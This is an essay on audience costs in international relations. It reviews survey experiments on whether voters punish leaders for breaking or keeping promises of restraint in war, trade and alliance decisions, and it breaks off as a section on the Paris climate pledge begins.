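# Do publics punish leaders for breaking promises of restraint, or for keeping them?

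## Audience costs and promises of restraint

An audience cost is the support that a leader loses at home for saying one thing to other countries and doing another. Political scientists developed the idea to explain military threats, where the threatened government has to guess whether a warning is sincere because a bluff can use the same words. Governments also make restraint pledges, which are public promises not to take an action they could take, such as entering a war, torturing prisoners, using nuclear weapons first, or building certain AI systems. Other states also have to judge whether these pledges are sincere, and they have little reason to rely on one if the leader who made it can drop it without consequence.

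If voters turn against leaders who break public promises, a rival can put some weight on a promise of restraint. Most of the evidence that voters do this concerns threats, however. A promise of restraint differs from a threat in an important way, because a public that wants action may resent the leader who keeps it.

### How a threat ties a leader's hands

The standard account comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). Fearon modelled a crisis between two states as a war of attrition, in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on.

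The audience cost is separate from the loss of whatever the two states are disputing. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011), which sets out Fearon's argument closely before attacking it, stresses this distinction. A leader who concedes the disputed issue loses the same amount by conceding it on the first day of the crisis as on the fiftieth. Audience costs add to that loss because the leader has publicly made demands or moved troops and then retreated.

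In Fearon's model, a leader who knowingly risks these extra costs shows the opponent that the issue matters, since a leader who cared less would have kept quiet. After enough public threats, a leader who would not have fought over the issue at the start may also come to prefer fighting to the humiliation of retreat. The economist Thomas Schelling had earlier compared this kind of commitment to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, which is dangerous because both drivers may do it. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience, typically a democracy, is less likely to back down, and that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states can.

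This is called tying hands, which means making a commitment believable by creating a penalty for breaking it later. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) contrasts it with sinking costs, where a leader spends resources up front, for instance by mobilising troops. Fearon's definition of tying hands covers a "threat or commitment", so it does not exclude promises of restraint. A pledge of restraint alone carries almost no sunk cost, so if voters make it believable, they must do so by tying the leader's hands.

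Michael Tomz (2009) presents the mechanism as a simple game in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*. Leader A demands something worth 1 that Leader B holds, and B can concede or resist. If B resists, A must either fight or back down, and backing down brings A a payoff *d*, which represents the reaction at home. A's threat to fight is credible only if *d* is worse for A than war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that war is worth −0.3 to A. If *d* is −0.1, A would rather back down than fight, and B can work this out, so the threat fails. If *d* is −0.5, A would rather fight, so B concedes unless the prize is worth a war.

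### What an empty threat costs

Scholars disagreed even about the sign of *d*. Some thought voters would punish a retreat. Others expected no reaction, because voters understand bluffing or care only about how the crisis ends, and a few suspected voters might give a leader credit for trying. Historical cases are poor evidence on this question. If leaders fear a backlash, they will avoid making threats they may have to abandon, so the cases in which voters would have been angriest will rarely occur.

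A survey experiment avoids this problem by using an invented crisis. The researcher writes two or more versions of a short scenario and gives each respondent one at random. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in party, age and willingness to go to war, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from what changed in the text. Researchers usually state the result in percentage points. If 33 percent of one group disapproves of a leader and 49 percent of another does, the effect is 16 points. This figure describes how differently the two groups answered a question and doesn't predict that 16 percent of voters would change their vote.

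Those two percentages are the central result of Tomz (2007), *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, which surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,127 American adults in 2004. Everyone read that a country had sent its military to take over a neighbour. Tomz randomly varied the attacker's strength, motives and political regime, and whether the invasion would affect American safety and the economy, so that the results would not depend on the details of one imagined crisis. Half the respondents then read that the president stayed out, and the other half that the president threatened to use force but did not follow through. In both versions the attacker conquered its neighbour, so the presidents did not differ in the outcome they achieved. The empty threat raised disapproval by 16 points, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 22. The increase in disapproval was larger when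 the president had escalated further before backing down.

Respondents also gave reasons for their disapproval. In *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015), 72 percent cited the president's saying one thing and doing another, or 61 percent excluding those who thought the president incompetent for misreading the situation. Most worried about their country's reputation for resolve, while a minority objected to the dishonesty itself. These reasons do not apply equally to a promise of restraint. Someone who dislikes inconsistency should object to a broken promise to stay out as much as to a broken threat, but someone who fears that the country will look weak has no such objection, because a leader who promised peace and then sent troops may look unreliable but hardly timid.

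Audience costs can influence a crisis only if leaders anticipate them. In 2006, Tomz and three students put nearly the same scenario to members of the British House of Commons and asked how most voters would react. Of those who read about an empty threat, 59 percent expected most voters to disapprove, against 15 percent of those who read that the prime minister stayed out. Only 47 members took part in this experiment, so the 44-point gap is imprecise (the interval runs from 19 to 66), but its direction is clear. The members were much less sure that democracy makes leaders more vulnerable. When asked who would be more likely to lose power after backing down, 46 percent named the democratic leader and 32 percent the dictator. Some reasoned that a dictator has nobody to share the blame with and depends on looking strong.

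Later experiments have mostly supported Tomz's findings. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) cite many studies in which citizens disapprove of a leader who backs down. Party loyalty does not seem to remove the effect. During the 2016 presidential transition, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, found that Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for an empty threat, though he could reduce the damage by saying that backing down was in America's interest.

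The effect is more doubtful outside surveys. Snyder and Borghard examined the international crises since 1945 and found hardly any in which audience costs mattered much. Leaders rarely made threats clear enough to commit them to act. Snyder and Borghard also found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Where the public did punish a leader, it had wanted a hard line before the threat was made, so it is difficult to tell whether people were angry about the unfulfilled threat or the policy. They also suspect that surveys draw respondents' attention to the contradiction between a leader's words and actions in a way that news coverage often does not. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a Duck of Minerva blog post about joint research with Nicholas Sambanis, similarly argues that earlier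 studies overestimate audience costs and that voters judge how competent the leader seems more than the damage to the country's reputation.

Tomz's 2007 experiment also did not compare the cost of backing down with the cost of going to war, as Trager and Vavreck (2011) observe in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*. A president who regrets a threat can no longer avoid having made it, and must either back down or fight. If voters would hate the war more than the retreat, an audience cost of 16 points will not make the president fight. Trager and Vavreck therefore measured approval at every outcome of the crisis, including war. Experiments on promises of restraint need to do the same, even more than experiments on threats do.

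### When breaking the promise means acting

A leader breaks a threat by failing to act, but breaks a promise of restraint by taking an action that some citizens will have wanted all along. Woodrow Wilson campaigned on keeping the United States out of the First World War and then took the country into it in 1917. Americans who had opposed the war had two grievances, the war and the broken promise, while those who had favoured it got the policy they wanted and could object at most to the broken promise.

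Hawks, who are inclined to use force against rivals, therefore have two reasons to dislike an abandoned threat, but a broken promise of restraint has both good and bad sides for them. The reverse is true for doves, who are inclined to conciliate rivals. The two cases would be symmetrical if public opinion were the same when leaders broke each kind of promise, but it probably is not. Leaders are most tempted to break a promise of restraint when the rival has done something alarming, which is also when more citizens want action.

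Levy and colleagues extended the usual model of a crisis to include promises of restraint, which they call negative commitments. Just as a leader can back out of a threat, a leader can "back in" by promising to stay out and then intervening. In their experiment, backing in reduced support for the president, though less than backing out did. They also point out that experiments on threats have generally treated "staying out" as a public statement that the country will stay out. On that reading, the president in Tomz's comparison group had made a small restraint pledge and kept it. Levy and colleagues added a version, missing from Tomz's experiment, in which that president then sent troops.

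The natural way to isolate the effect of a restraint pledge is to compare a leader who made one with a leader who promised nothing, since a threat is also a commitment. The leader either promised restraint or did not, and then either acted or held back, which gives four outcomes. We can answer two separate questions by looking at two differences between these outcomes.

The *penalty for breaking* is approval of a leader who acts without having promised restraint, minus approval of one who acts after promising it. Both leaders take the same action, so voters' opinions of the action cancel out, and the difference measures their disapproval of the broken promise. It is the counterpart of Tomz's 16-point difference, which compares two presidents who did not use force.

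The *margin for keeping* is approval of a leader who keeps a restraint pledge minus approval of a leader who breaks the same pledge. It is the relevant comparison for a leader who has already made the pledge and is deciding whether to keep it. The margin is negative when the public approves more of the leader who breaks the pledge.

Adding and subtracting the approval of a leader who acts without a promise shows how the two fit together:

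margin for keeping = penalty for breaking + (approval for holding back as promised − approval for acting without a promise)

The term in brackets is mostly policy preference, meaning what citizens want done regardless of what the leader promised, plus any credit they give the leader for keeping the promise. It can be negative, and it can be larger than the penalty.

An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose that a rival has begun to arm, and that a survey experiment on whether to respond in kind finds these levels of approval:

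| | Leader holds back | Leader acts |
|---|---|---|
| Promised restraint | 40% | 48% |
| Promised nothing | 40% | 60% |

In this example, 60 percent of the public approves of a leader who acts without having promised restraint, and 48 percent approves of one who acts after promising it, so breaking the promise lowers approval by 12 points. But the public also prefers action to restraint by 20 points, so a leader who keeps the promise gets 40 percent approval, 8 points less than one who breaks it. The public here punishes leaders both for breaking promises of restraint and for keeping them. A researcher who had collected only the ratings for leaders who acted (the right-hand column) would have reported that the promise tied the leader's hands.

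The pledge in the example can still change what a leader does. Without it, holding back would have left the leader's approval 20 points lower than acting, and with it the gap is 8 points. A leader who privately favours restraint, and would accept a 10-point loss of approval for it, therefore holds back only after promising to. For a leader who cares only about approval, the pledge changes the decision only when the public prefers action by between 0 and 12 points. Below that range this leader would hold back without a promise, and above it the leader would act despite one. A rival deciding whether to believe the promise therefore needs to know how strongly the public wants action as well as how much it minds a broken promise.

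## Promises to stay out of a war

In an experiment in the summer of 2014, Levy and colleagues found that breaking a promise to stay out of a war lowered Americans' approval of the president by about 12 points. Researchers who repeated the experiment in 2021 found no such penalty.

### The 2014 experiment

Levy and colleagues recruited 2,226 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read that a foreign country had invaded its neighbour, in wording that followed Tomz's experiment as closely as possible. Some then read that the president "said the United States would stay out of the conflict". Others read that the president had threatened to send forces to help push the attacker out if the attack continued. The attack continued in every version, and the president either sent troops or did not.

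In this design, two presidents kept their word and two broke it. In the earlier experiment by Trager and Vavreck, only a president who had threatened force used it. Two further groups read about a president who changed course after receiving new information. The researchers avoided loaded phrases such as "backed down" and "stood firm", and did not say whether the intervention succeeded or how many soldiers died.

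Respondents rated the president's handling of the situation on a seven-point scale. The table gives the share who approved strongly or somewhat.

| What the president said | What the president did | Approval | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out | Stayed out | 51% | 369 |
| Promised to stay out | Sent troops (backed in) | 41% | 372 |
| Promised to stay out | Sent troops, citing new information | 51% | 370 |
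| Threatened force | Sent troops | 53% | 365 |
| Threatened force | Did not send troops (backed out) | 29% | 372 |
| Threatened force | Did not send troops, citing new information | 65% | 378 |

Two of these presidents sent troops without citing new information. The one who had threatened to do so got 53 percent approval, and the one who had promised not to got 41 percent. The estimated penalty for breaking a promise to stay out was therefore 12 points (95 percent interval, 4 to 19). The estimated penalty for an empty threat was 22 points (16 to 30), and a gap this large between the two penalties would be unlikely to arise by chance alone.

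Fifty-one percent approved of the president who promised to stay out and did so, 10 points more than approved of the president who broke that promise. The group sizes imply an interval of roughly 3 to 17 points for this difference. A president who had made this promise and cared only about approval would therefore have kept it.

That result depends on what respondents thought of the war. Approval was almost the same for the president who stayed out as promised and the one who fought as threatened (51 and 53 percent), so a 12-point penalty for breaking the promise was easily enough to make staying out the more popular choice. Respondents had little reason to feel strongly about the war, since the scenario named neither country and described no danger to the United States.

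The sample was younger, more male and more educated than the American population. About 86 percent of respondents were under 44, compared with 44 percent of American adults. The effects were similar in size within groups such as men and women, although some estimates became too imprecise to rule out chance. Respondents had also rated the president's first statement before they learned what happened next, which might have made the contradiction more noticeable. A smaller follow-up survey without that early question gave much the same results.

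### The president who said nothing

The 12-point figure only approximates the penalty for breaking a promise to stay out, because the president in the comparison group had threatened force, and the experiment had no president who said nothing and then sent troops. In an article for a general audience, *When presidents ‘back in’ to foreign conflicts, here’s what happens*, the same four researchers describe the 12-point fall as relative to a president who issued a threat from the start and followed through (Poast, McKoy and colleagues, 2017).

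The threat could raise or lower the comparison president's approval. Some respondents may give a president credit for carrying out a threat. If so, a president who fought after saying nothing would have scored below 53 percent, and the true penalty for breaking the promise would be less than 12 points. Others may dislike a president for threatening war at all, a reaction researchers call a belligerence cost. Takei and colleagues list it among several reactions that simple comparisons between staying out and backing down do not separate.

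Belligerence costs could account for the whole difference between backing out and backing in if respondents took 17 points off any president who broke a commitment and 5 points off any president who threatened force. A president who stayed out as promised would lose nothing and get 51 percent approval, while one who made an empty threat would lose both amounts and get 29 percent. If a president who sent troops without saying anything beforehand would have had 58 percent approval, one who sent them after threatening force would get 53 percent, and one who sent them after promising to stay out would get 41 percent.

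The example reproduces exactly the approval levels that Levy and colleagues found, even though its voters punish a broken promise and a broken threat equally. The apparent gap arises because the threat lowers approval of both the president who backs out and the president with whom the experiment compares the one who backs in. One can always choose numbers that fit four results in this way, so the example is not evidence that voters reason like this. But it shows that the penalty for breaking a promise, compared with saying nothing, could be 17 points or well under 12. The 10-point margin for keeping a promise does not have this problem, because both presidents in that comparison made the same promise.

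### New information as an excuse

Leaders who change their minds usually offer a reason. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz studied how such reasons affect public reactions to empty threats. In their experiment, 33 percent approved of a president who never became involved in a crisis, and 39 percent approved of one who made a threat and then withdrew it because of new information. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, but the president who backed down did no worse.

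Levy and colleagues applied the same idea to promises of restraint. In their version, the president broke a promise to stay out after receiving new information suggesting that involvement was in the country's interest, and military experts agreed that the United States should become involved. Approval of this president rose from 41 to 51 percent. That was 2 points below approval of the president who had threatened force and used it, with an interval from 9 points below to 6 points above. It equaled approval of the president who kept the promise, so the advantage of keeping the promise fell from 10 points to zero.

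The effect on empty threats was much larger. Approval was 29 percent for a president who backed out without new information, but 65 percent for one who backed out after learning that involvement was not in the country's interest. That president was also 14 points more popular than one who had stayed out from the beginning. The text had combined new intelligence with advice from military experts, so the researchers later ran a survey that separated them. Each alone reduced the penalty for inconsistency, and intelligence seemed to help slightly more.

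It isn't clear that respondents forgave the broken promise. The president who broke it had the support of military experts, while the text mentioned no such support for the comparison president, who had threatened force and used it. Respondents may have preferred a war that experts recommended. If expert support adds 10 points to either president's approval, the comparison president would have reached 63 percent with it, and the 12-point penalty would remain. An experiment could separate these explanations by including a president who had made no promise and intervened on the same information.

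The zero margin may also be too favourable to restraint. The 51 percent who approved of staying out had read nothing about intelligence or advice in favour of intervening. Nobody rated a president who kept the promise despite such intelligence and expert advice. Since expert advice and intelligence moved approval by 36 points when they favoured staying out, a president who openly rejected intelligence and advice in favour of war might have scored well below 51 percent. Voters would then have rewarded breaking the promise, and a president who wanted to keep it would have some reason to hide the intelligence.

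How easily a leader can use this excuse matters a great deal to a rival. Respondents in the experiment were told as fact that the president had new information, but a real president has to persuade the public of this, often while opponents dispute the evidence. The public may not be hard to persuade. In the experiment by Evers and colleagues on empty threats, even Democrats who doubted Donald Trump's credibility accepted his explanation that backing down was in America's interest. Trump had also repeatedly promised to stay out of the conflict in Syria, and his administration cited new intelligence when it struck a Syrian airfield in April 2017. Poast and colleagues saw little sign that his public standing had dropped, although they were writing less than a week after the strike.

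### Why backing in may cost less

Levy and colleagues offer two explanations for the smaller penalty, though the choice of comparison group may also have contributed to it. One is that respondents may assume that a president who abandons a promise of peace must have learned something new. The researchers asked respondents who had read about an unexplained change of course how likely it was that new information had caused it. The share who thought it likely was 8 points higher for backing in than for backing out (interval 2 to 14).

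This could explain part of the difference, but probably not much. Telling people about new information raised approval of backing out by 36 points. If merely assuming such information had the same effect, approval would change by about 3 points for an 8-point difference in how many people assumed it, but the two penalties differ by 10 points. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because people who like the intervention may assume for that reason that the president had good grounds for it.

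The assumption would help explain why explicit information did less for the president who backed in, since more people already believed such information existed. But an 8-point difference in belief again looks too small to account for the gap in approval gains, which were 10 points for the president who backed in and 36 for the one who backed out. Levy and colleagues call the asymmetry surprising and leave it to further research.

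Their other explanation is that the promise to stay out was worded less specifically than the threat. The threat specified what would trigger American action, so respondents could easily see that the condition had been met and the president had done nothing. The promise had no conditions or time limit, and Levy and colleagues suspect that many respondents silently added "at this time". If so, a president who later sent troops would have changed policy as circumstances changed, without clearly breaking a promise.

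They did not test this, but propose comparing a plain statement that "we will not intervene" with one limited to the present and one that rules out intervention under any circumstances. If they are right, breaking a more definite pledge would bring a larger penalty. A pledge could also state the conditions under which it would lapse, which would make some breaches as easy to recognise as an empty threat while giving the leader an accepted way out if those conditions were met. The promise in the 2014 experiment had neither feature, so the results may understate how severely voters would punish a leader for breaking a carefully drafted commitment.

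### Competence, reputation and credibility

After rating the president, respondents answered questions about the president's competence, the reputation of the United States, and whether other countries would believe American threats and promises in future. Compared with staying out, making an empty threat raised the share who called the president incompetent by more than 30 percentage points. The shares who saw damage to the country's reputation and to its credibility rose by similar amounts.

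Breaking a promise to stay out raised the share who called the president incompetent by only 8 points and had little effect on views of the country's reputation. But the share who thought other countries would be unlikely to believe future American commitments rose by more than 30 points, about as much as after an empty threat.

Levy and colleagues suggest that a country could lose credibility without losing reputation because respondents took "reputation" to mean a reputation for carrying out threats, which a president who goes to war does not obviously damage. This fits the reasons people gave for disliking empty threats in Tomz's study, where most worried about the country's resolve.

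Respondents recognised that breaking a promise of restraint would make the United States harder to believe, but their approval of the president fell only about half as much as it did for an empty threat. New information did little to change opinions of competence or reputation after a president broke a promise to stay out, probably because the damage was already small, and it reduced the harm to credibility only modestly.

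The researchers treat these answers as preliminary, since the questions overlap and respondents may have understood them differently. In a later round, they also asked whether the president had handled the situation in the morally right way. Breaking either kind of commitment lowered these ratings, but as before, backing in lowered them less than backing out.

### The 2021 replication

*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment, run in July and August 2021. Citizens again punished a president for an empty threat, but a president who promised to stay out and then intervened received no less support than one who behaved consistently.

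Respondents in 2021 still punished empty threats. That effect should also have weakened if they had been reading carelessly or had stopped caring about anything a president said beforehand, so both explanations are unlikely. The contrast between the two results also counts against the idea Levy and colleagues set out to test, that voters punish inconsistency whichever kind of commitment a leader breaks. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* therefore suggests that earlier work may have overstated the importance of inconsistency, or that its effects may depend on the period and context.

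Chance may explain much of the difference between the results. The interval around the original 12-point estimate extended down to 4 points, so the true penalty in 2014 could have been much smaller. With groups the size of those Levy and colleagues used, an experiment would fail to detect a true 5-point penalty nearly three times in four. The same modest penalty could therefore have produced a clear result in one year and no detectable result in another.

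Events might also have changed how Americans reacted. The replication took place while the United States was withdrawing from Afghanistan, and Kabul fell in the middle of August. Even if the public had become more willing to see troops sent abroad, that alone would not remove the penalty. Both presidents in the comparison sent troops, so the change should have helped them equally. The penalty would shrink only if people who favoured an intervention also cared less about the promise it broke. That is plausible, and it would weaken restraint pledges, because the penalty would be smallest when the public most wanted action.

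The threat in the comparison group may matter here too. If Americans in 2021 had come to dislike threats of war as much as broken promises, the president who threatened force and used it would have lost as much approval as the one who promised to stay out and then sent troops. The experiment would then show no penalty even though voters still objected to the broken promise. A comparison group in which the president said nothing before sending troops would have been useful in 2014, and even more useful in the replication.

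Kai Quek's 2017 study, which used a similar design, also found that citizens punished a leader for breaking a commitment to peace. Together, the experiments suggest that voters sometimes punish a broken promise to stay out of a war, but less reliably than they punish an empty threat. If the true penalty were 6 points, half the original estimate, and opinion about the war were as evenly balanced as in 2014, the margin for keeping the promise would be about 4 points. A small shift of opinion towards intervention would eliminate it.

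### How promises look from abroad

Levy and colleagues asked Americans to guess whether other countries would still believe the United States. A later experiment asked Americans about other countries' promises instead. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read a scenario set in the 2030s in which either China or Japan announced a massive military build-up. Half of each group also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment, China's to a peaceful rise or Japan's to military restraint. Everyone then said how likely they would be to believe that country's commitments in future.

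Mentioning the earlier commitment reduced the share of respondents who were likely to believe China by 18 percentage points. The share for Japan fell by 5 points, which was not statistically significant. On a finer four-point scale, Japan's credibility fell slightly, from 3.07 to 2.91, and China's fell by 0.40, more than twice as much. Americans seem to hold a rival to its promises of restraint more strictly than they hold an ally.

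This experiment shares little with the one on backing in except the question about credibility, which the researcher adapted from Levy's. The promises were long-standing national policies rather than a leader's statement about a particular war, and the country broke them by building up arms. The respondents were foreigners, who cannot vote the leader out, so the results are evidence about a country's reputation abroad, not about audience costs at home.

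The comparison was cleaner in one way, since respondents judged the same build-up with or without a reminder of the promise, and the baseline involved no threat. But the reminder told them that the build-up could count as a violation, a claim that a government accused of breaking a vague commitment would normally dispute. The researcher also measured wider consequences, namely support for the change of policy, willingness to work with the government, and trust in the government and its citizens. Only three of the eight comparisons showed a significant loss, and none showed a larger loss for China than for Japan. People who stop believing a country's promises may still be willing to cooperate with it.

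A damaged reputation can make later assurances less believable. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) described a dispute over islands in the East China Sea in which China threatened force but promised peace if the United States conceded. Americans who read that China had broken commitments in another dispute rated its assurance about 0.3 points less credible on a five-point scale. The version they read also described more aggressive behaviour by China in the past, so it is hard to know how much of the effect came from the broken commitments.

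Domestic punishment can make a promise believable only if people in the rival country also expect it. In October 2025, Takei and colleagues tested this for threats by telling 1,404 Americans about a country that objected to an American military base in a neighbouring state. In some versions its leader threatened to remove the base by force, but in every version the country did nothing. Respondents expected the leader's approval at home to be 28.6 points lower after the empty threat than when no threat was made. They expected almost the same loss for a dictator (30.0 points) as for an elected leader (27.1).

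For promises of restraint, the question is whether people expect a rival's citizens to punish their leader for attacking after promising not to. They have less reason to expect this if the attack would benefit those citizens. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) raise this doubt about American promises not to use powerful AI against other states, suggesting that voters may see little reason to penalise a leader who breaks a promise to a rival, especially when the country seems to profit. The 2014 experiment does not settle this, because the president's promise was aimed at the American public at least as much as at the attacker. Only the respondents who read about new information were told that intervening would serve American interests. They approved more of the broken promise, which is consistent with the doubt, but they had also read that military experts favoured intervention.

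## Trade, climate and alignment commitments

In the 2014 experiment on staying out of a war, Americans were about evenly divided over the war, so a modest penalty for breaking the promise made keeping it the more popular choice. But many real pledges concern issues on which people already have opinions. A worker whose job depends on a tariff may not care that the tariff breaks a treaty. Snyder and Borghard suspected that much of the anger attributed to broken threats was anger about policy. Experiments on trade, alliances and climate change make it possible to compare reactions to a broken commitment with reactions to the policy itself.

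### Breaking a trade agreement

A free trade agreement is a pledge of restraint because each government promises not to raise trade barriers. In *Promises or policies*, Chaudoin (2014) asked whether voters who dislike a breach object to the broken promise or to the barriers. The working paper, Chaudoin (2012), gives detailed figures, which may differ slightly from those in the published article.

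In 2012, Chaudoin recruited about 3,500 Americans through Mechanical Turk, 2,128 of whom appear in the main comparison. Participants read about an invented American company that made metal brackets and was losing customers to a cheaper European producer. In the story, some analysts urged the president to restrict imports to save jobs at the company. Chaudoin varied the opposing argument across four groups. One group read none, and another read that restrictions would violate free trade agreements with Europe and that Europe would sue at the World Trade Organization. A third group read that construction firms would have to lay off workers. The last group read a placebo, a vague statement that restrictions would have bad consequences and were not worth the cost.

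The president imposed the restrictions in every version. Approval was 69 percent among people who had read no opposing argument and 58 percent among those who had read about the agreements, so the estimated penalty for breaking them was 11 points (interval roughly 5 to 17). That is close to the penalty for backing in to a war. The argument about construction jobs lowered approval by only 1 point.

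Part of the 11 points may come from hearing any objection at all. The placebo lowered approval by 4 points, though this could be due to chance. The agreements lowered approval by 6 to 7 points more than the placebo did, with an interval of about 1 to 12.

Respondents may also have feared the lawsuit more than they disliked the broken promise. In a follow-up survey of about 500 people, Chaudoin tested three reasons for respecting the agreements. Some read that the United States would be going back on its word, others that Europe would retaliate against American products, and others that the World Trade Organization would rule the restrictions illegal. Each reason lowered approval by roughly 10 to 13 points. The broken promise had the smallest effect, which narrowly missed statistical significance. However, each group had fewer than 125 people, too few to rank the three reasons.

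Voters have three reasons to object when their government breaches a trade agreement: it gave its word, it submitted to a court, and other states have an agreed way to retaliate. A government that simply announces it will not do something has also given its word, but it has not submitted to a court and other states may have no such way to retaliate, so voters would have fewer reasons to object to a breach.

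### Voters who already have a view

Later in the main survey, after unrelated questions, Chaudoin asked whether the government should encourage or discourage international trade. The table shows approval of the president who restricted imports.

| View of trade | No opposing argument | Told that restrictions broke agreements | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage it | 57.6% | 52.4% | −5.2 |
| Neither | 73.5% | 59.5% | −14.0 |
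| Discourage it | 95.2% | 88.9% | −6.3 |

The breach mattered most to people with no view on trade. Chaudoin argues that protectionists had to weigh the agreements against their reasons for wanting barriers, while supporters of free trade already had reasons to disapprove and learned of only one more. This explanation is less convincing for the free traders, because more than half of them approved of the restrictions when they read no opposing argument, and learning of the breach could still have changed their minds.

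The difference between the groups is also uncertain. The comparison includes only 162 people with no view on trade. Their approval fell about 8 points further than other people's, but the margin of error on that difference is around 16 points either way. The placebo also lowered their approval by almost 8 points, so they may have been easier to sway with any argument, including one in favour of the breach.

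Chaudoin tried to confirm the pattern by asking half of a new sample leading questions that linked trade to lost jobs. News of the breach lowered approval by 2 points in that half and by 10 points in the other. The result fits the pattern, but the samples were again too small to establish a difference. Oddly, the leading questions also seem to have slightly lowered approval of the restrictions.

The evidence that policy preferences strongly affected approval is much firmer. Among people who had heard nothing about agreements, protectionists were 38 points more likely than free traders to approve of the same restrictions. Even protectionists who knew the president had broken an agreement were far more approving than free traders who did not know this.

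Chaudoin finds a similar division in a real case. Kenya ratified the treaty of the International Criminal Court in 2005, and the court later began proceedings against six politicians over violence around the 2007 election. In a January 2012 poll, 82 percent of people in the western region of Nyanza were happy that the court was pursuing the suspects, compared with 44 percent in the Central region. The whole country had made the same commitment, but the accused politicians were more popular in some regions than in others.

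Every president in the trade experiment restricted imports, so the experiment can't show how voters would have treated one who kept the agreements. Elections offer some evidence on the opposite promise, to restrict imports. In *Trade Policy is Back in the News*, Guisinger (2021) observes that American politicians who promised protection and did not deliver it suffered little at the polls, arguably because the North American Free Trade Agreement received little attention once it had passed. Trade has since become a prominent partisan issue, which Guisinger argues makes it harder for voters to hold a president to account, because their views on trade now follow their party. Voters who adopt a president's new position have little reason to punish the president for changing it.

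### Hawks, doves and partisans

Policy preferences can affect reactions to threats in the same way. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) argue in *Decomposing Audience Costs* that publics punish leaders who make empty threats both for being inconsistent and for having threatened force at all (the "belligerence cost").

To separate disapproval of a threat from disapproval of backing out of it, an experiment needs a president who makes the threat and carries it out. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, approval was 2 points higher for a president who fought as threatened than for one who made no threat and stayed out, and 24 points lower for one who backed out than for one who fought. On average, then, respondents did not mind a threat that led to war.

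Doves may have disliked the threat and the war about as much as hawks liked them, so strong reactions on both sides would largely cancel out in this average. The 24-point loss also includes disappointment among respondents who wanted the president to fight, as well as dislike of inconsistency.

Hawks also seem to worry that inconsistency will damage the country's reputation, while doves seem to worry just as much about the damage from belligerence and intervention.

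Republicans punished Trump's empty threat as much as Democrats did. Evers and colleagues also tested versions in which Barack Obama or "The President" made the threat, and concluded that the public does not judge abandoned threats along party lines.

This result gives some support to the idea that voters can hold their own side to its word. But the crisis was invented and the parties had no established positions on it, so a Republican could criticise Trump's empty threat without giving up a Republican policy. A president who breaks a climate pledge or a trade agreement may be doing what the party's supporters want, so they can approve of the breach without feeling any particular loyalty to the president.

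### South Korea and the Quad

Lee, Yang and Son (2025), in *US allies' foreign policy alignment in an era of great power competition*, tested both kinds of broken promise in an experiment about South Korea joining the Quad, an issue on which the public leaned clearly to one side. The Quad is a security partnership of the United States, Japan, India and Australia, widely regarded as a counterweight to China. The 845 South Korean respondents, surveyed in December 2021, read that the United States had asked their country to join and that China had threatened economic sanctions against any country that did.

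The South Korean president promised either to join or not to join, and then either kept or broke the promise. Respondents rated the president's decision from 0 to 10. The table shows how each president scored relative to the one who promised not to join and kept that promise.

| What the president promised | What the president did | Difference in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Not to join | Did not join | baseline |
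| Not to join | Joined | +0.10 |
| To join | Joined | +1.04 |
| To join | Did not join | −0.95 |

Lee and colleagues focused mainly on the president who promised to join and then gave way to China. This president scored 0.95 points below the one who refused from the start (interval 0.52 to 1.38). Following Kertzer and Brutger, they split this difference into a gain of 1.04 points for siding with the United States and a loss of 1.99 points, which they call the cost of inconsistency.

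The second figure also reflects policy preference, because the president who broke the promise to join kept South Korea out of a group that most respondents apparently wanted to be in. Comparing presidents who took the same action removes that effect. The penalty for breaking a promise was 0.95 points among presidents who stayed out of the Quad and 0.94 points (1.04 minus 0.10) among those who joined. South Koreans seem to have punished the broken promise of restraint as severely as the broken promise to act, unlike the Americans whom Levy and colleagues surveyed.

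A president had much more to gain from keeping a promise to join the Quad than from keeping a promise to stay out. Keeping the promise to join raised the president's score by 1.99 points, whereas a president who kept the promise to stay out scored 0.10 points lower than one who broke it, a difference well within the range of chance. Breaking a promise lowered the score by about 0.95 points, but respondents preferred joining to staying out by slightly more than that, so the two effects roughly cancelled out for a president who had promised to stay out. If the public had been somewhat keener on the Quad, it would have rewarded the president for breaking that promise.

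As in the war experiments, the comparison president had made the opposite promise rather than no promise. This makes the size of the penalty uncertain but does not affect the margin for keeping the promise.

Lee and colleagues also examined who punished the president for giving way to China. Respondents who strongly distrusted China rated this president about 1.7 points lower than the one who had never promised to join, while those who strongly trusted China gave a rating about 1.9 points higher. The reversal had no statistically significant effect on ratings among people who thought Chinese military dominance would benefit South Korea. Ratings also varied with attitudes to the American alliance. The retreat reduced ratings by 2.8 points among respondents who considered the alliance vital to the country's influence and raised them by about 1.9 among those who firmly rejected that idea.

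The size of the reward is doubtful. About 85 percent of respondents distrusted China, so the estimate for people who strongly trusted it depends on few answers and on a straight line fitted to everyone else's. The statistical model also relies on the assumption that attitudes to China or the alliance affected ratings of the other three presidents equally, although two of them had joined the Quad and one had not. Some of the apparent reward for breaking a promise to the United States may therefore be satisfaction at staying out of the Quad. Such voters would still favour the president, but they would be responding to the policy more than to the reversal.

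### The Paris pledge

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries set their own targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions and face no formal penalty for missing them. If voters punish a government for missing its target, they supply much of the enforcement that the agreement lacks.

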